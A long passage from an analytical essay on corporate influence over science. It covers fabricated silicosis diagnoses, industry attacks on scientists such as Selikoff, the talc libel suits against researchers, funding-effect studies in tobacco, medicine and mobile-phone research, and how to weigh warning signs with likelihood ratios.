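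### The silica ruling

A federal court in Texas produced better evidence. About 76 people filed silicosis claims in Mississippi in 2001, and more than 10,600 did in 2002. In *In Re Silica Products Liability Litigation*, Judge Jack (2005) took charge of over 10,000 claims, most of them from Mississippi, and required a fact sheet on every plaintiff. The 9,083 sheets named about 8,000 doctors who had treated the plaintiffs, but only 12 who had diagnosed silicosis.

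Jack let the defendants question the 12 doctors. One, James Ballard, had read one woman's X-ray twice, finding signs of asbestosis for an asbestos lawsuit and signs of silicosis for the silica lawsuit. The defendants produced 12 more examples of him reversing a reading like this. He admitted that being told which disease to look for could sway him. Another doctor, Barry Levy, had completed 1,239 evaluations in 72 hours, or about three and a half minutes each, without meeting the plaintiffs. He had spent 17.6 hours on an earlier case with a single plaintiff.

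The lawyers had decided which disease to look for, and they or the screening companies had supplied the work histories. Jack concluded that the diagnoses "were manufactured for money". She also wrote that some of the claims were probably legitimate and that silica dust was still injuring workers.

Her formal decision was much narrower than her criticism. She found she had no jurisdiction over most of the cases and sent them back to state courts. In the one case where she ruled on the evidence, she excluded two doctors' testimony and ordered a law firm to pay 1 per cent of the hearings' cost, about $8,250 by her estimate. RAND (2009) attributed the exposure of the diagnoses partly to the fact sheets and the questioning of the doctors. Companies often settle such claims before anyone sees that information.

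### Payment, repeat hiring and lawyers' control

Both sides pay their experts, so payment alone is a poor way to tell a sound opinion from a bad one. How the expert is paid is a better guide. Ballard usually charged $45 per X-ray, so he earned more by reading more films, while Bernstein charged by the hour and had no such reason to hurry. Still, it was misleading to call Bernstein's hourly pay a grant, because readers expect a scientist with a grant to have more freedom than a contractor.

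Repeat hiring shows that clients like an expert's answers, but not whether he changed his views to please them or already held them. Comparing his work for lawyers with his ordinary practice is more useful. Todd Coulter, another of the silica doctors, had diagnosed about six people with silicosis in ten years at his own clinic. In 11 days of screening for lawsuits, he diagnosed it in about half of some 600 people. Former sandblasters are more likely than most patients to have the disease, but hardly by enough to explain the difference.

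Control by lawyers is the most informative of the three, because lawyers can determine which facts the expert sees and the wording that reaches the reader. It is also the hardest for an outsider to detect. Lawyers are entitled to choose and prepare witnesses, but a journal's readers assume that the scientists decided what to write. Where lawyers have been involved, the best remedy is for other people to examine the data, as Gitlin's team did with the plaintiffs' X-rays. Georgia-Pacific had already given its data to the plaintiffs when it lost its appeal, but the court did not require it to give the data to the journals.

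## Attacks on critics

Injured workers demanded the data behind Georgia-Pacific's studies, and companies have made similar demands of scientists whose findings hurt them. Companies have also attacked such scientists' characters and targeted their jobs and finances.

Criticism addresses a scientist's work, for example by claiming that a study counted the wrong people, which better data could settle. An attacker targets the scientist, or something the scientist needs to keep working, such as a salary, access to factories or money for lawyers. Attackers tend to repeat a charge after the scientist has answered it, and to overlook the same fault in their own allies. Companies often criticize a scientist's work and also attack the scientist, so readers have to check each charge separately.

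### Selikoff's character

Irving Selikoff was the asbestos industry's best-known opponent from 1964 until his death in 1992. Around the time of his conference in October 1964, lawyers for the Asbestos Textile Institute, a manufacturers' group, wrote to urge caution in public discussion of the subject, to avoid damaging and misleading news stories. Industry groups later monitored his speeches and press coverage.

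In his 1973 speech to the textile makers, Swetonic said that asbestos had become a target because the industry was vulnerable, someone was willing to lead the attack, and Congress had provided the means. He also complained that Selikoff and his followers had made skilful use of the unfavourable data in the medical literature, and so conceded that the data existed.

Swetonic objected that Selikoff had applied the insulation workers' death rate to the whole industry. This was a legitimate criticism, and further work could answer it. In 1982 Selikoff and two colleagues estimated exposure separately for different trades and projected between about 8,000 and 10,000 deaths a year from asbestos-related cancer for the rest of the century.

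McCulloch and Tweedale (2007), in *Shooting the messenger*, describe how Selikoff's opponents portrayed him as a media zealot with bogus qualifications and flawed science. They say that the industry or its sympathisers inspired most of the attacks, and that the campaign was organised and lasted for much of his career.

### The missing medical degree

American medical schools limited the number of Jewish students in the 1930s, and many of them went to Scotland instead. Selikoff, who was Jewish, graduated from Columbia University in 1935 and entered a medical college in Glasgow the next year, according to Schachtman Law's *Selikoff Timeline & Asbestos Litigation History (Revised)*. Bartrip (2003), in *Irving John Selikoff and the strange case of the missing medical degrees*, traced his training across three continents up to 1945, called it brief, patchy and in some respects substandard, and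 concluded that he never obtained the M.D. he repeatedly claimed. Selikoff practised medicine for decades, and in 1955 he shared a Lasker Award, a leading American medical prize, for work on a tuberculosis drug.

If Bartrip is right, Selikoff misled people about himself, which matters most where they had to take his word. Schachtman Law's *Selikoff and the Mystery of the Disappearing Testimony* (2010) cites two Pennsylvania decisions, from 1972 and 1973, in cases where Selikoff had been an expert witness for the claimants. Anyone weighing his opinion there had good reason to want the truth about his training. It matters much less to the 1964 study, because the names of the 632 insulation workers came from union records and other researchers could repeat the work elsewhere. In 1971 Peter Elmes and Marion Simpson reported a large excess of the same cancers among insulation workers in Belfast.

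Egilman, Tweedale and several others replied to Bartrip in 2004 with an article whose title called his paper an attack on Selikoff. Tweedale and McCulloch drew on Selikoff's archive at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York for *Science is not sufficient* (2007). They judged the most serious criticisms of him ill-founded or false, and found him more conservative than earlier writers had suggested. The two sides disagree less than their language implies, since Selikoff could have claimed a degree he didn't have and still been right about insulation workers.

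Schachtman Law's *Scientific Prestige, Reputation, Authority & The Creation of Scientific Dogmas* condemns the attacks on Selikoff's ethnicity but reasonably argues that his training, advocacy and mistaken claims are fair subjects for criticism. Selikoff's defenders are also right to ask who inspired the criticism, because that is a reason to check it carefully. But an accusation of bias doesn't answer the criticism. Whether Selikoff had an M.D., for example, has to be checked against university records, whatever the critic's motives.

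### Jobs and access to factories

William E. Smith studied industrial causes of cancer at New York University, where his superior was Anthony Lanza. Johns-Manville's lawyers had helped to reword Lanza's survey of asbestos workers in 1934. Egilman and colleagues say that Lanza was still consulting for companies, and that he dismissed Smith in 1956 because Smith was interested in industrial carcinogens, particularly asbestos.

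Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute had already complained to Smith about Lanza. In a letter of August 1955, he blamed Lanza's lobbying for ending his field studies in 1951 and for interfering with his laboratory work on occupational cancer. A project with a chromate manufacturer had stopped for a long time before he managed to restart it. Hueper's account is better evidence of the interruptions, which he experienced himself, than of their cause, because he was inferring what Lanza had said to other people.

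Hueper had been through something similar at the chemical company DuPont, which dismissed him in 1937. While there, he had shown that an ingredient of dyes caused bladder cancer in dogs. At the National Cancer Institute, the government paid his salary, but he still needed companies to let him into their plants, so they could stop his field research without getting him fired.

Asbestos executives in the 1950s also discussed commissioning research to counter Hueper's articles. Unlike cutting off his access, this was a legitimate response, provided they were willing to publish whatever the research found. The cigarette companies, by contrast, supported Hueper, who doubted that smoking was the main cause of lung cancer.

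A dismissal alone is poor evidence of retaliation. Egilman and colleagues say that Lanza was also involved when the Saranac Laboratory dismissed Vorwald in 1953, two years after Vorwald published the asbestos experiments without the tumours, as the sponsors wanted. Gerrit Schepers, who recovered the omitted tumour results, later lost the same job. The sponsors had a motive to remove him, but the laboratory had other troubles. The tuberculosis sanatorium it had grown up alongside closed in 1954, after antibiotics made sanatoria unnecessary. The case for retaliation is stronger for Smith, since Egilman and colleagues name both the man who dismissed him and the research that man objected to.

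### Subpoenas for research data

Selikoff's data became a target in the 1980s, when smokers who had also worked with asbestos were suing cigarette makers. In a 1979 report, he and Hammond had compared lung cancer death rates among about 17,800 insulation workers with those among non-smokers who had not worked with asbestos.

| Exposure | Relative risk of death from lung cancer |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
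| Asbestos only | about 5 |
| Smoking only | about 11 |
| Both | about 53 |

The two risks roughly multiply, since 5 times 11 is 55. Among men with both exposures, smoking contributed to about 91 per cent of the lung cancer deaths (48 out of 53) and asbestos to about 79 per cent (42 out of 53). The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because most of the deaths needed both causes. Each industry could truthfully say that the other's product had contributed to most of the deaths.

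R. J. Reynolds, Philip Morris and American Tobacco demanded the data by subpoena from Mount Sinai and from the American Cancer Society, where Hammond had worked. Selikoff was neither a party to the lawsuits nor a witness in them. In 1987 a New York state judge quashed the subpoenas as too burdensome. The companies then made narrower requests through the federal courts and allowed the researchers to remove names. In 1989 a federal appeals court upheld orders to comply.

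The companies had a good argument. Plaintiffs' experts could rely on the published figures, but a defendant with only those figures can't look for errors or try another analysis. The figure of 5 was also imprecise, because few of the non-smoking insulation workers had died of lung cancer. But Selikoff's staff would have had to spend time preparing old files for a dispute they had not joined, and the workers had not expected cigarette makers to read their answers. Removing names and making the companies pay the costs deals with much of these objections.

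Asbestos companies wanted the workers' questionnaires for a different reason. Schachtman Law's *The Selikoff* prints a letter in which Barry Castleman, the plaintiffs' expert, warned Selikoff that the companies hoped to learn when the men had first heard of the danger. Men who said they had known since the 1940s might lose their claims. He wrote that plaintiffs' lawyers feared careless answers written with hindsight. The risk of such answers is a fair reason to question them in court, but the letter also confirms that the defendants were looking for relevant evidence.

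In 1991 Paul Fischer of the Medical College of Georgia and his colleagues reported that many young children recognised Joe Camel, the cartoon character in R. J. Reynolds's advertisements. The company subpoenaed the names and telephone numbers of the children, who were between three and six years old. This request went well beyond what anyone needed to check the study. Names might help to expose invented interviews, but an independent auditor could have checked for those without giving the company the families' telephone numbers.

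### The talc suits

The names of the participants mattered more in a recent dispute over talc, a mineral that sometimes contains asbestos. Johnson & Johnson sold talc-based baby powder for decades. A subsidiary it formed to handle the resulting lawsuits, now called Pecos River Talc, has sued researchers over two 2020 papers about people with mesothelioma. According to the papers, the patients' only known exposure to asbestos was through cosmetic talc.

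| | Jacqueline Moline's paper | Theresa Emory, John Maddox and Richard Kradin's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 33 | 75 |
| Errors the authors have acknowledged | One patient had smoked cigarettes with asbestos filters | Eight patients were already in Moline's paper, and three had other significant exposures |
| Position by late August 2026 | Suit continuing | Authors won, and the company said it would appeal |

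Moline, a doctor in New York State, has testified in more than 200 cases alleging that the company's products caused mesothelioma, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cancer Study Doctor Says J&J Libel Suit Is Meant to Intimidate* (2026). She published an erratum about the smoker in May 2023, the month the subsidiary sued her. A judge dismissed the suit in June 2024, ruling that the US Constitution protected her statements as tentative scientific conclusions. Retraction Watch's *Editors won’t retract talc and cancer article J&J says is false* reports that the company obtained the patients' names in March 2025 through a subpoena in another case, that it then gave the journal until 15 May to retract the paper or face legal action, and that the editors refused.

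In February 2026 an appeals court sent the case back so that the company could amend its complaint (Mealey's *3rd Circuit Remands To Allow J&J Affiliate To Amend Suit* (2026)). By early March a New Jersey judge had revived the libel claim because of new evidence and allegations about whether Moline's data were authentic (Law360's *Pecos River Talc LLCC v. Moline*). The judge decided only that the claim could proceed and did not find that Moline had made anything up. Moline has countersued under a law meant to protect people from lawsuits over public speech. The company told the court in July that the law does not apply (Mealey's *J&J Entities Say Talc Study Author’s Anti-SLAPP Claim Faulty* (2026)).

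Emory, Maddox and Kradin are pathologists who testify mainly for plaintiffs. A February 2025 ruling let Johnson & Johnson's talc subsidiary sue them for trade libel, which means harming a business with false statements about its product, but not for false advertising (*J&J's talc subsidiary can bring trade libel but not Lanham Act claims*, 2025). On 19 August 2026, Judge Jamar Walker of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled for the doctors (*Pecos River Talc LLC v. Theresa Swain Emory, et al*, 2026). The company had to show that the doctors knew their statements were false or seriously doubted them, and Walker found that no reasonable jury could conclude this from the evidence.

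Emory had tried to avoid duplicates by comparing her patients with Moline's table and removing four cases that looked too similar. She had also telephoned Moline, who said she couldn't reveal names. She and her co-authors had excluded 65 people with other exposures, but they had taken "known exposure" to mean significant exposure. One draft had described the patients' exposure as "either solely or predominantly" to cosmetic talc, but the published paper left out that qualification.

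Walker decided only what the doctors believed, not whether the paper was accurate. Most readers would take "only known exposure" to mean that there was no other exposure, so the company had found a real fault, which it could not have found without the patients' names. The two papers described 108 cases. Removing eight duplicates leaves 100, and removing the four patients the authors concede they should have left out leaves at least 96. The company disputes others. But neither paper had a comparison group, so neither could have measured how much talc raises the risk of mesothelioma, even if all 108 cases had been sound.

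A published correction could fix such errors. Authors who are sued must also pay lawyers, or find someone who will, and could owe damages if they lose. In October 2025 the company asked the court to make the three doctors reveal who was paying for their defence, suggesting that it might be a law firm that sues talc suppliers (Bloomberg Law's *J&J Talc Unit Presses Doctors to Reveal Legal Defense Funders* (2025)). The funder's identity was relevant to the doctors' possible bias, but a scientist who depends on such help could lose it once the funder is named.

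Some of the authors' conduct also hurt their case. In March 2026 a judge ruled that a jury would hear that Kradin, one of the three, had deleted emails about the article when he had a duty to keep them (Law360's *Pecos River Talc LLC v. Emory et al*). Walker later found that Kradin's habit of deleting all his emails didn't show he knew the article was wrong.

Scientists can also sue for libel. In *TC Heartland LLC v. Susan S. Schiffman* (Eagles 2026), the maker of the sweetener Splenda sued a researcher over public comments she made after publishing a study of Splenda's main ingredient. She countersued over what the company had written online about her scholarship and integrity.

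In the talc dispute, the company calls Moline's paper a product of litigation, and she calls its lawsuit intimidation. Walker noted that working as a plaintiffs' expert can't by itself prove malice. The patients' work histories and sworn testimony can show whether a patient once worked with asbestos brakes, but neither side's motives can.

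## How well the warning signs separate false assurances from true ones

Most readers can't check patients' work histories or rerun a rat experiment, so they look at who paid for the research. A warning sign is a visible feature of how a company produced an assurance, such as sponsorship, that may show the assurance follows the company's interest instead of the evidence. It is useful only if it appears more often with false assurances than with true ones. Researchers have mostly measured something easier, the tendency of sponsored studies to reach conclusions that suit the sponsor more often than other studies do. This is called the funding effect.

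### The funding effect in tobacco and medicine

*Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) covers 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Two trained assessors, who did not know the authors' names or the study's hypotheses, scored each review's quality and helped classify its conclusion. The study counted authors as having tobacco ties if they were known to have taken the industry's money or participated in activities it sponsored.

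| Authors | Concluded "not harmful" | Other conclusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tobacco ties | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Without known ties | 10 | 65 | 75 |

Barnes and Bero then adjusted for the reviews' quality, topic, year and peer review. Only tobacco ties predicted the conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88.4 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5. The interval is wide because only two reviews by authors with ties did not call passive smoking harmless. *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, a BMJ news item, said that such authors were 88 times more likely to call it harmless, but this confuses odds with probability. The table shows that 94 per cent of reviews by authors with ties called it harmless, against 13 per cent of the others, so the conclusion was about seven times as likely.

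The figures show that a reader could not have spotted the problem by grading the reviews for quality. Most readers could not have checked for sponsorship either, because three quarters of the reviews did not disclose their funding. The figures don't show that money changed anyone's mind, since the companies could have picked reviewers who already agreed with them.

The funding effect is much smaller in medicine. The 2017 update of Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Andreas Lundh, Bero and three others, reviewed 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

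| Outcome | Sponsored studies relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable result on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Favourable result on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusion agrees with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

The first figure implies that if half of independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 per cent of sponsored studies would. Some of that difference may have an innocent explanation, because companies tend to pay for large trials of drugs that have already done well in small ones. The result on harms, which matters most for safety assurances, came from only four papers and is too imprecise to use.

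Cochrane also found that the standard checks for bias could not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did as well as others on most of these checks and better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment). But their conclusions matched their own results less often, which a reader can check without inside information.

Openness about methods may not help much in telling false assurances from true ones either. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded by industry alone and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. They favoured the sponsor in 90 per cent of trials with a publicly available protocol and 84 per cent of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Only five trials had shared their data,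 too few to show whether open data makes a difference.

All these studies measure how often sponsored researchers reach a favourable conclusion, not how often that conclusion is wrong. Every passive smoking review that concluded "not harmful" was wrong, including those by the ten authors without known ties. To learn how often the same warning sign accompanies a true assurance, researchers would need to study products that turned out to be safe, which tobacco and asbestos did not.

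### Mobile phones

Mobile phones are a closer comparison. They emit radiofrequency radiation, which heats tissue at high levels but, unlike X-rays, has too little energy to knock electrons out of atoms. In the 1990s people began to worry that holding a phone against the head might cause brain tumours or other harm, and phone companies paid for some of the research.

Huss, Egger and colleagues (2006), in *Source of Funding and Results of Studies of Health Effects*, reviewed 59 experiments that exposed volunteers to mobile phone radiation, usually for less than an hour, and measured their brain waves, mental performance, hormones, heart function or symptoms.

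| Source of funding | Experiments | Reported at least one statistically significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Industry only | 12 | 4 (33%) |
| Public bodies or charities | 11 | 9 (82%) |
| Industry and others | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Not reported | 22 | 17 (77%) |

Studies funded only by industry had about one-ninth the odds of reporting an effect that studies with public or charitable funding had. The groups were small, and their experiments differed. Five of the 12 industry studies measured hormones and none tested mental performance, while three of the publicly funded studies tested mental performance and none measured hormones. The gap remained when Huss and colleagues adjusted for several such differences, one at a time.

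They did not claim that the publicly funded studies were the accurate ones. A typical study in that group reported ten outcomes. If the outcomes were independent and the radiation had no effect, such a study would have a 40 per cent chance of at least one significant result. The industry's studies typically reported more outcomes, which gave them more chances of a false positive, yet most of them reported no effect. Selective reporting could have caused this, but so could other differences between the experiments.

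The main review of mobile phones and cancer found no increase in head tumours, though anyone who knew the history of tobacco might have concluded in 2006 that phone companies were hiding a cancer risk. The World Health Organization commissioned the review, *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk* (Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues, 2024), which included 63 articles with participants from 22 countries. People who used mobile phones developed glioma, the most common malignant brain tumour, at 1.01 times the rate of people who did not (interval 0.89 to 1.13). The review also found no increase in five other categories of head tumour, defined by tumour type or patient group. For the three most studied tumours, the risk did not rise with years of use, hours of calls or number of calls.

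National cancer figures support this. Karipidis and colleagues cite simulations showing that if phone use raised glioma risk by 50 per cent after ten years, the increase would have been visible in several countries' statistics. Those statistics show no such increase. In New Zealand, the glioma rate fell slightly between 1995 and 2020, while phone use became almost universal (Elwood and Karipidis, 2026, *Health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields, and the World Health Organization's programme*).

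The experiments that showed the funding effect did not study cancer, so the comparison is inexact. Huss and colleagues had considered including population studies of disease, but found that nearly all of them had public funding. The WHO's reviews of experiments on volunteers are a better match. The Swiss expert group BERENIS summarised them in *Assessment of WHO-commissioned systematic reviews on health effects of RF-EMF* (2025). The reviewers concluded with moderate or high confidence that the radiation did not affect symptoms such as headache or most measures of mental performance. But 32 of the 59 earlier experiments had measured brain waves, which were not among the topics the WHO chose. The assurance that phones don't cause headaches has therefore held up better than the assurance that they have no effect on the brain.

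### Industry money in the cancer studies

Phone companies helped pay for Interphone, a large study that compared brain tumour patients with healthy people in 13 countries. Two phone industry associations contributed through an international cancer charity. *Diagnostic radiological examinations and risk of intracranial tumours in adults*, an Interphone paper, states that the funding agreements guaranteed the researchers' complete scientific independence and that the terms were public. *Mobile phones and head tumours* quotes the study's protocol, which barred funders from seeing results before publication, except that they could be told in confidence up to seven days ahead. The same article adds that some of the researchers also had money from phone companies in their own countries.

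Interphone had industry money, yet it produced evidence against the industry's product. It found no increased risk overall but a small increase among the heaviest users, which helped lead the International Agency for Research on Cancer to classify radiofrequency radiation as "possibly carcinogenic" in 2011.

The agency also relied on studies by Lennart Hardell's group in Sweden, which reported clearer increases and had only public funding. A reader who sorted the studies by sponsor would have trusted these most. But Karipidis and colleagues noticed that the group found about as much extra risk per hour from cordless home phones as from mobile phones, although cordless phones emit between a tenth and a hundredth as much power as early mobiles. Patients looking for a cause of their tumours most likely overestimated their past use of both, an error that checking the funding would not have revealed.

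### What the phone reviews leave open

Karipidis and colleagues rated their evidence on mobile phones as moderate certainty. Elwood and Karipidis explain that observational studies, however well done, could not score higher under the rating system they used. The confidence interval for glioma includes an increase in risk of up to 13 per cent, and the one for brain tumours in young people runs from 0.74 to 1.51. Most participants had used older phones, which emitted more power than later models, but no study of cancer had yet examined 5G networks directly. The review found no eligible studies of tumours in adults exposed to radiation from phone masts and broadcasting antennas.

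The evidence on phones is also limited in duration. The longest category of phone use in the main analysis was ten years or more, whereas mesothelioma often appears 30 to 40 years after asbestos exposure. National statistics now cover more than 30 years of handheld phones, but far fewer years in which almost everyone used one.

Animal studies are the strongest reason for doubt. *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies* (Mevissen and colleagues, 2025), another review partly funded by the WHO, reported with high certainty that the radiation increased gliomas and a rare heart tumour in male rats. According to ARPANSA's *Commentary on the systematic review of radiofrequency field exposure and animal cancer* (2026), German radiation-protection scientists replied that the review had departed from its published protocol and contained many errors.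 ARPANSA, the Australian radiation agency, employs Karipidis, so its summary of the dispute is not neutral. Mevissen and colleagues say that applying their results to people is particularly complex.

National bodies have read the evidence differently. The French health agency found no relationship between radiofrequency exposure and cancer in October 2025 (ARPANSA's *ANSES finds no relationship between radiofrequency exposure and cancer* (2026)). BERENIS found the evidence as a whole too ambivalent for firm conclusions, though it saw hardly any indication of substantial harm. KEMF (2026), a German government centre, reports that the cancer agency plans to reassess its 2011 classification by 2029. The assurance about brain tumours has held up well so far, but it isn't proven for every use of the technology.

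### The likelihood ratio

One case can't show how often sponsorship accompanies true assurances, but it does show why the question matters. A likelihood ratio measures how much more often a sign appears with false assurances than with true ones. As an invented example, suppose companies have made 1,000 assurances, of which 200 (20 per cent) are false.

| | Common sign | Rare sign |
|---|---|---|
| False assurances with the sign | 180 of 200 (90%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
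| True assurances with the sign | 640 of 800 (80%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.125 | 10 |
| Chance that an assurance with the sign is false | about 22% | about 71% |
| Chance that an assurance without it is false | about 11% | about 14% |

The common sign appears in 90 per cent of the 200 false assurances, but finding it raises the chance of falsehood only from 20 to 22 per cent, because most honest companies show it too. A historian who studied only the false assurances would wrongly think it was the better of the two signs. The rare sign is much more informative when it appears, but it is absent from 60 per cent of the false assurances, so not finding it is only mildly reassuring.

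The chance that a given assurance is false also depends on how common false assurances are. If only 5 per cent were false, finding the rare sign would raise the chance to about 34 per cent, so the assurance would still probably be true. If half were false, it would raise the chance to 91 per cent. Someone who starts by assuming that an industry resembles tobacco has already chosen a high starting figure, and would be counting the resemblance twice if they also treated it as a sign.

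### Why related signs can't be multiplied

If two signs are independent, a reader can multiply their likelihood ratios. Suppose the rare sign is a contract letting the sponsor approve manuscripts, with a ratio of 10. A second sign, a company lawyer's comments on the draft, is equally rare and has the same ratio. The starting odds are 200 false assurances to 800 true ones, or 1 to 4. Multiplying by 10 twice gives odds of 25 to 1, so an assurance with both signs would seem to have a 96 per cent chance of being false.

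Lawyers usually comment on drafts because a contract lets them, so these two warning signs tend to occur together. If they always did, both would pick out the same 112 assurances, of which 80 (71 per cent) are false, and checking for the second sign would not help separate the false assurances from the true ones.

In practice, signs often overlap only in part. Suppose that lawyers commented on 72 of the 80 false assurances with such a contract and on 24 of the 32 true ones. Then 72 of the 96 assurances with both signs, or 75 per cent, are false. The second sign adds something, but far less than you would expect from its own ratio. The reader needs to know how well it separates false assurances from true ones among those that already have the first sign.

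A long checklist makes it easy to count the same evidence more than once. One weak warning sign might raise the chance that an assurance is false from 20 to about 22 per cent. Ten such signs would together raise it to about 45 per cent if they were independent, but only to about 22 per cent if all ten follow from the company having paid for research.

### Lists of tactics

Two papers from 2021 offer such checklists. Tess Legg, Jenny Hatchard and Anna Gilmore built their Science for Profit Model from published accounts of corporate influence in eight industries. They grouped what they found into five broad strategies:

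- influencing how scientists conduct and publish research
- influencing how people interpret it, so as to undermine unwelcome findings
- spreading the industry's scientific messages through seemingly separate voices
- shaping the rules on how policy makers use science
- building trust in the industry and its messages

Rebecca Goldberg and Laura Vandenberg's *The science of spin* compared the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, the makers of the weedkiller atrazine, and a group of scientists around the Marshall Institute, an American think tank that disputed climate research. It identified 28 tactics. All five groups had used five of them, including attacking the design of studies and gaining the support of reputable people.

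None of the three lists of warning signs has a comparison group of companies whose products proved safe. Goldberg and Vandenberg chose their five cases because of the cases' destructive effects on health and the environment. Legg and her colleagues worked from a literature about misconduct. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) draws on tobacco, asbestos, oil and soft drinks, and states that "we should expect much the same" from digital technology.

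The lists of warning signs give only the first half of a likelihood ratio, because they don't show how often the same signs appear when an assurance is true. All five of Goldberg and Vandenberg's groups attacked the design of studies, but a company with a safe product would do so too if someone published a bad study saying it was dangerous. The lists are more useful for showing how influence works and where to look for it. Counting the signs a company shows can't give the probability that it is lying, and the lists were never designed for that.

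Researchers could compare how often the warning signs accompany true and false assurances by choosing a set of disputed products without regard to how the disputes ended. Assessors could then record which signs were present, using only what outsiders knew at some early date and, where possible, without being told the product's name. Blinding would matter because someone who knows that cigarettes kill people will find the Frank Statement more sinister than a similar advertisement for a harmless product. Barnes and Bero blinded the assessors who judged the quality of the passive smoking reviews.

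### Ranking the signs

Without such a study, any ranking is a judgement. The ranking below is based on how often an honest company with a safe product would show each sign, and how soon an outsider could see it.

| Sign | How diagnostic | How visible |
|---|---|---|
| Informed staff privately contradict the public claim | Very high | Usually hidden until a lawsuit or leak |
| The sponsor removes or withholds unwelcome results | Very high | Hidden, though former staff may know |
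| Published papers misstate the sponsor's role | High | Visible once someone compares them with other records |
| The sponsor can veto publication | Fairly high | Hidden, but outsiders can ask for the contract |
| Critics of a study won't say what evidence would change their minds, or excuse the same fault in studies they like | Fairly high | Public |
| The company cites its research as an answer, but the projects could not have found harm | Fairly high | Public if it lists its grants |
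| A study's conclusion goes beyond its own results | Moderate | Public |
| The company targets a critic's job or income | Moderate | Sometimes public |
| The company paid for the research | Low | Public if the authors disclose it |
| The company disputes studies or hires a publicity firm | Very low | Often public |

The first sign ranks highest because an honest company would seldom have several informed scientists writing that its product was dangerous. Withholding results is nearly as strong a sign when the results are sound and bear on the disputed claim, though a company may also withhold a botched experiment. A veto over publication is a weaker sign because companies also keep one to protect patents and may never use it. Targeting a critic ranks in the middle because a company with a safe product may sue over a claim it believes is false.

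The signs visible to the public are mostly weaker than the hidden ones, which is why public arguments about funding so often go unresolved. With some effort, though, an outsider can look for three fairly informative signs: a sponsor's veto over publication, critics who won't commit to a standard of evidence or apply it evenly, and research projects that could not have found harm. An outsider can't detect any of these just by knowing who paid. The Interphone study, for example, took industry money but gave its sponsors no veto, and its funding terms were open to inspection.

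Researchers who considered how universities might accept tobacco money reached a similar view of what matters. Their eight criteria, as listed by Freeman and colleagues, include ownership of the data, freedom to publish, an independent research agenda and the governance of the fund. The researchers compared four ways of raising the money, and none did well on every criterion. Voluntary company contributions were the most feasible but the least acceptable to public health groups.

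A company's refusal to show its contracts is suspicious, but it is strong evidence of bad terms only if companies with good contracts normally publish them.

### Is it a fallacy to judge a claim by its source?

Companies and their scientists often object that critics should judge the work, not who paid for it. Freeman and colleagues record this among the arguments for accepting tobacco money, along with the claim that peer review ensures validity. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is indeed an error, which logicians call the genetic fallacy. If a cigarette company's statistician finds a mistake in a calculation, the mistake is there whoever pays her, and anyone can check by redoing the calculation.

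The objection fails when readers have to take something on trust. They can't tell from a paper's text whether the researchers ran the experiment as described, left out inconvenient results, or tried five designs before choosing the one they reported. Cochrane found that sponsored trials passed most of the usual checks for bias but still favoured the sponsor more often, so judging the work alone would miss whatever caused the difference.

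The passive smoking reviews show how much to discount conclusions from authors with industry ties. Of the 31 authors with tobacco ties, 29 called passive smoking harmless when it was harmful. If it had been harmless, at most all 31 would have said so. Their conclusion was therefore at most 1.07 times as likely if passive smoking was harmless as if it was harmful, and should hardly have changed anyone's mind. Only 13 per cent of the authors without ties called it harmless. If 80 per cent of them would have done so if it had been harmless (an invented but plausible figure), the same conclusion from one of them was about six times as likely if passive smoking was harmless as if it was harmful.

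A sponsored assurance of this kind deserves almost no weight. It isn't evidence of harm, though, since the same authors would also have defended a harmless product. It deserves more weight as outsiders gain access to the full data, the protocol and a list of every study the company ran, because they then have much less to take on trust.

Judging sources also requires getting the facts about them right. In their letter *Concerning mobile phone use and risk of acoustic neuroma* (2006), Boice and McLaughlin complained that Hardell and a colleague had linked their institute to the phone maker Motorola. They said no such link had ever existed and that the Swedish government had requested their review of the phone studies, with no industry funding. The review had criticised Hardell's methods, and any reader could check those criticisms against his published papers.

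Non-financial interests matter too. Microwave News' *Old Wine in New Bottles* (2024) objected that many of the WHO cancer review's authors had close ties to the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection, which writes the exposure guidelines that most countries follow. Karipidis is a member. The objection is fair, because evidence that phones cause cancer would embarrass the commission. Elwood and Karipidis concede that few scientists are free of interests, if only because they want to support their own earlier results. But Karipidis's team registered its protocol in advance and listed later changes, and its main result did not depend on any single study. Critics can challenge those choices directly, as *Health and safety practices and policies concerning human exposure to RF/microwave radiation* does for another of the WHO reviews, saying that it excluded about 99.5 per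 cent of the relevant research on oxidative stress, a kind of chemical damage to cells.

### Funded alarm

The same reasoning applies to people who profit from a warning. Huss and colleagues found one phone experiment paid for by a company that sold devices to shield people from the radiation, and left it out of their analysis. That company had as much interest in finding an effect as a phone maker had in finding none. Huss and colleagues also allowed that public bodies and charities might be more likely to fund researchers with an environmentalist agenda, who could overestimate the effects.

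Lawyers for injured people need evidence of harm, as the case of the plaintiffs' X-ray readers showed. Campaign groups raise money from frightened donors, and a company may pay for research on the dangers of a rival's product. Scientists who first report a hazard also have reputations to protect. A warning from any of these sources is weak evidence by itself if the source would nearly always have raised the alarm even if the product were safe, just as an assurance is weak evidence if its source would have given it whether or not the product was safe.

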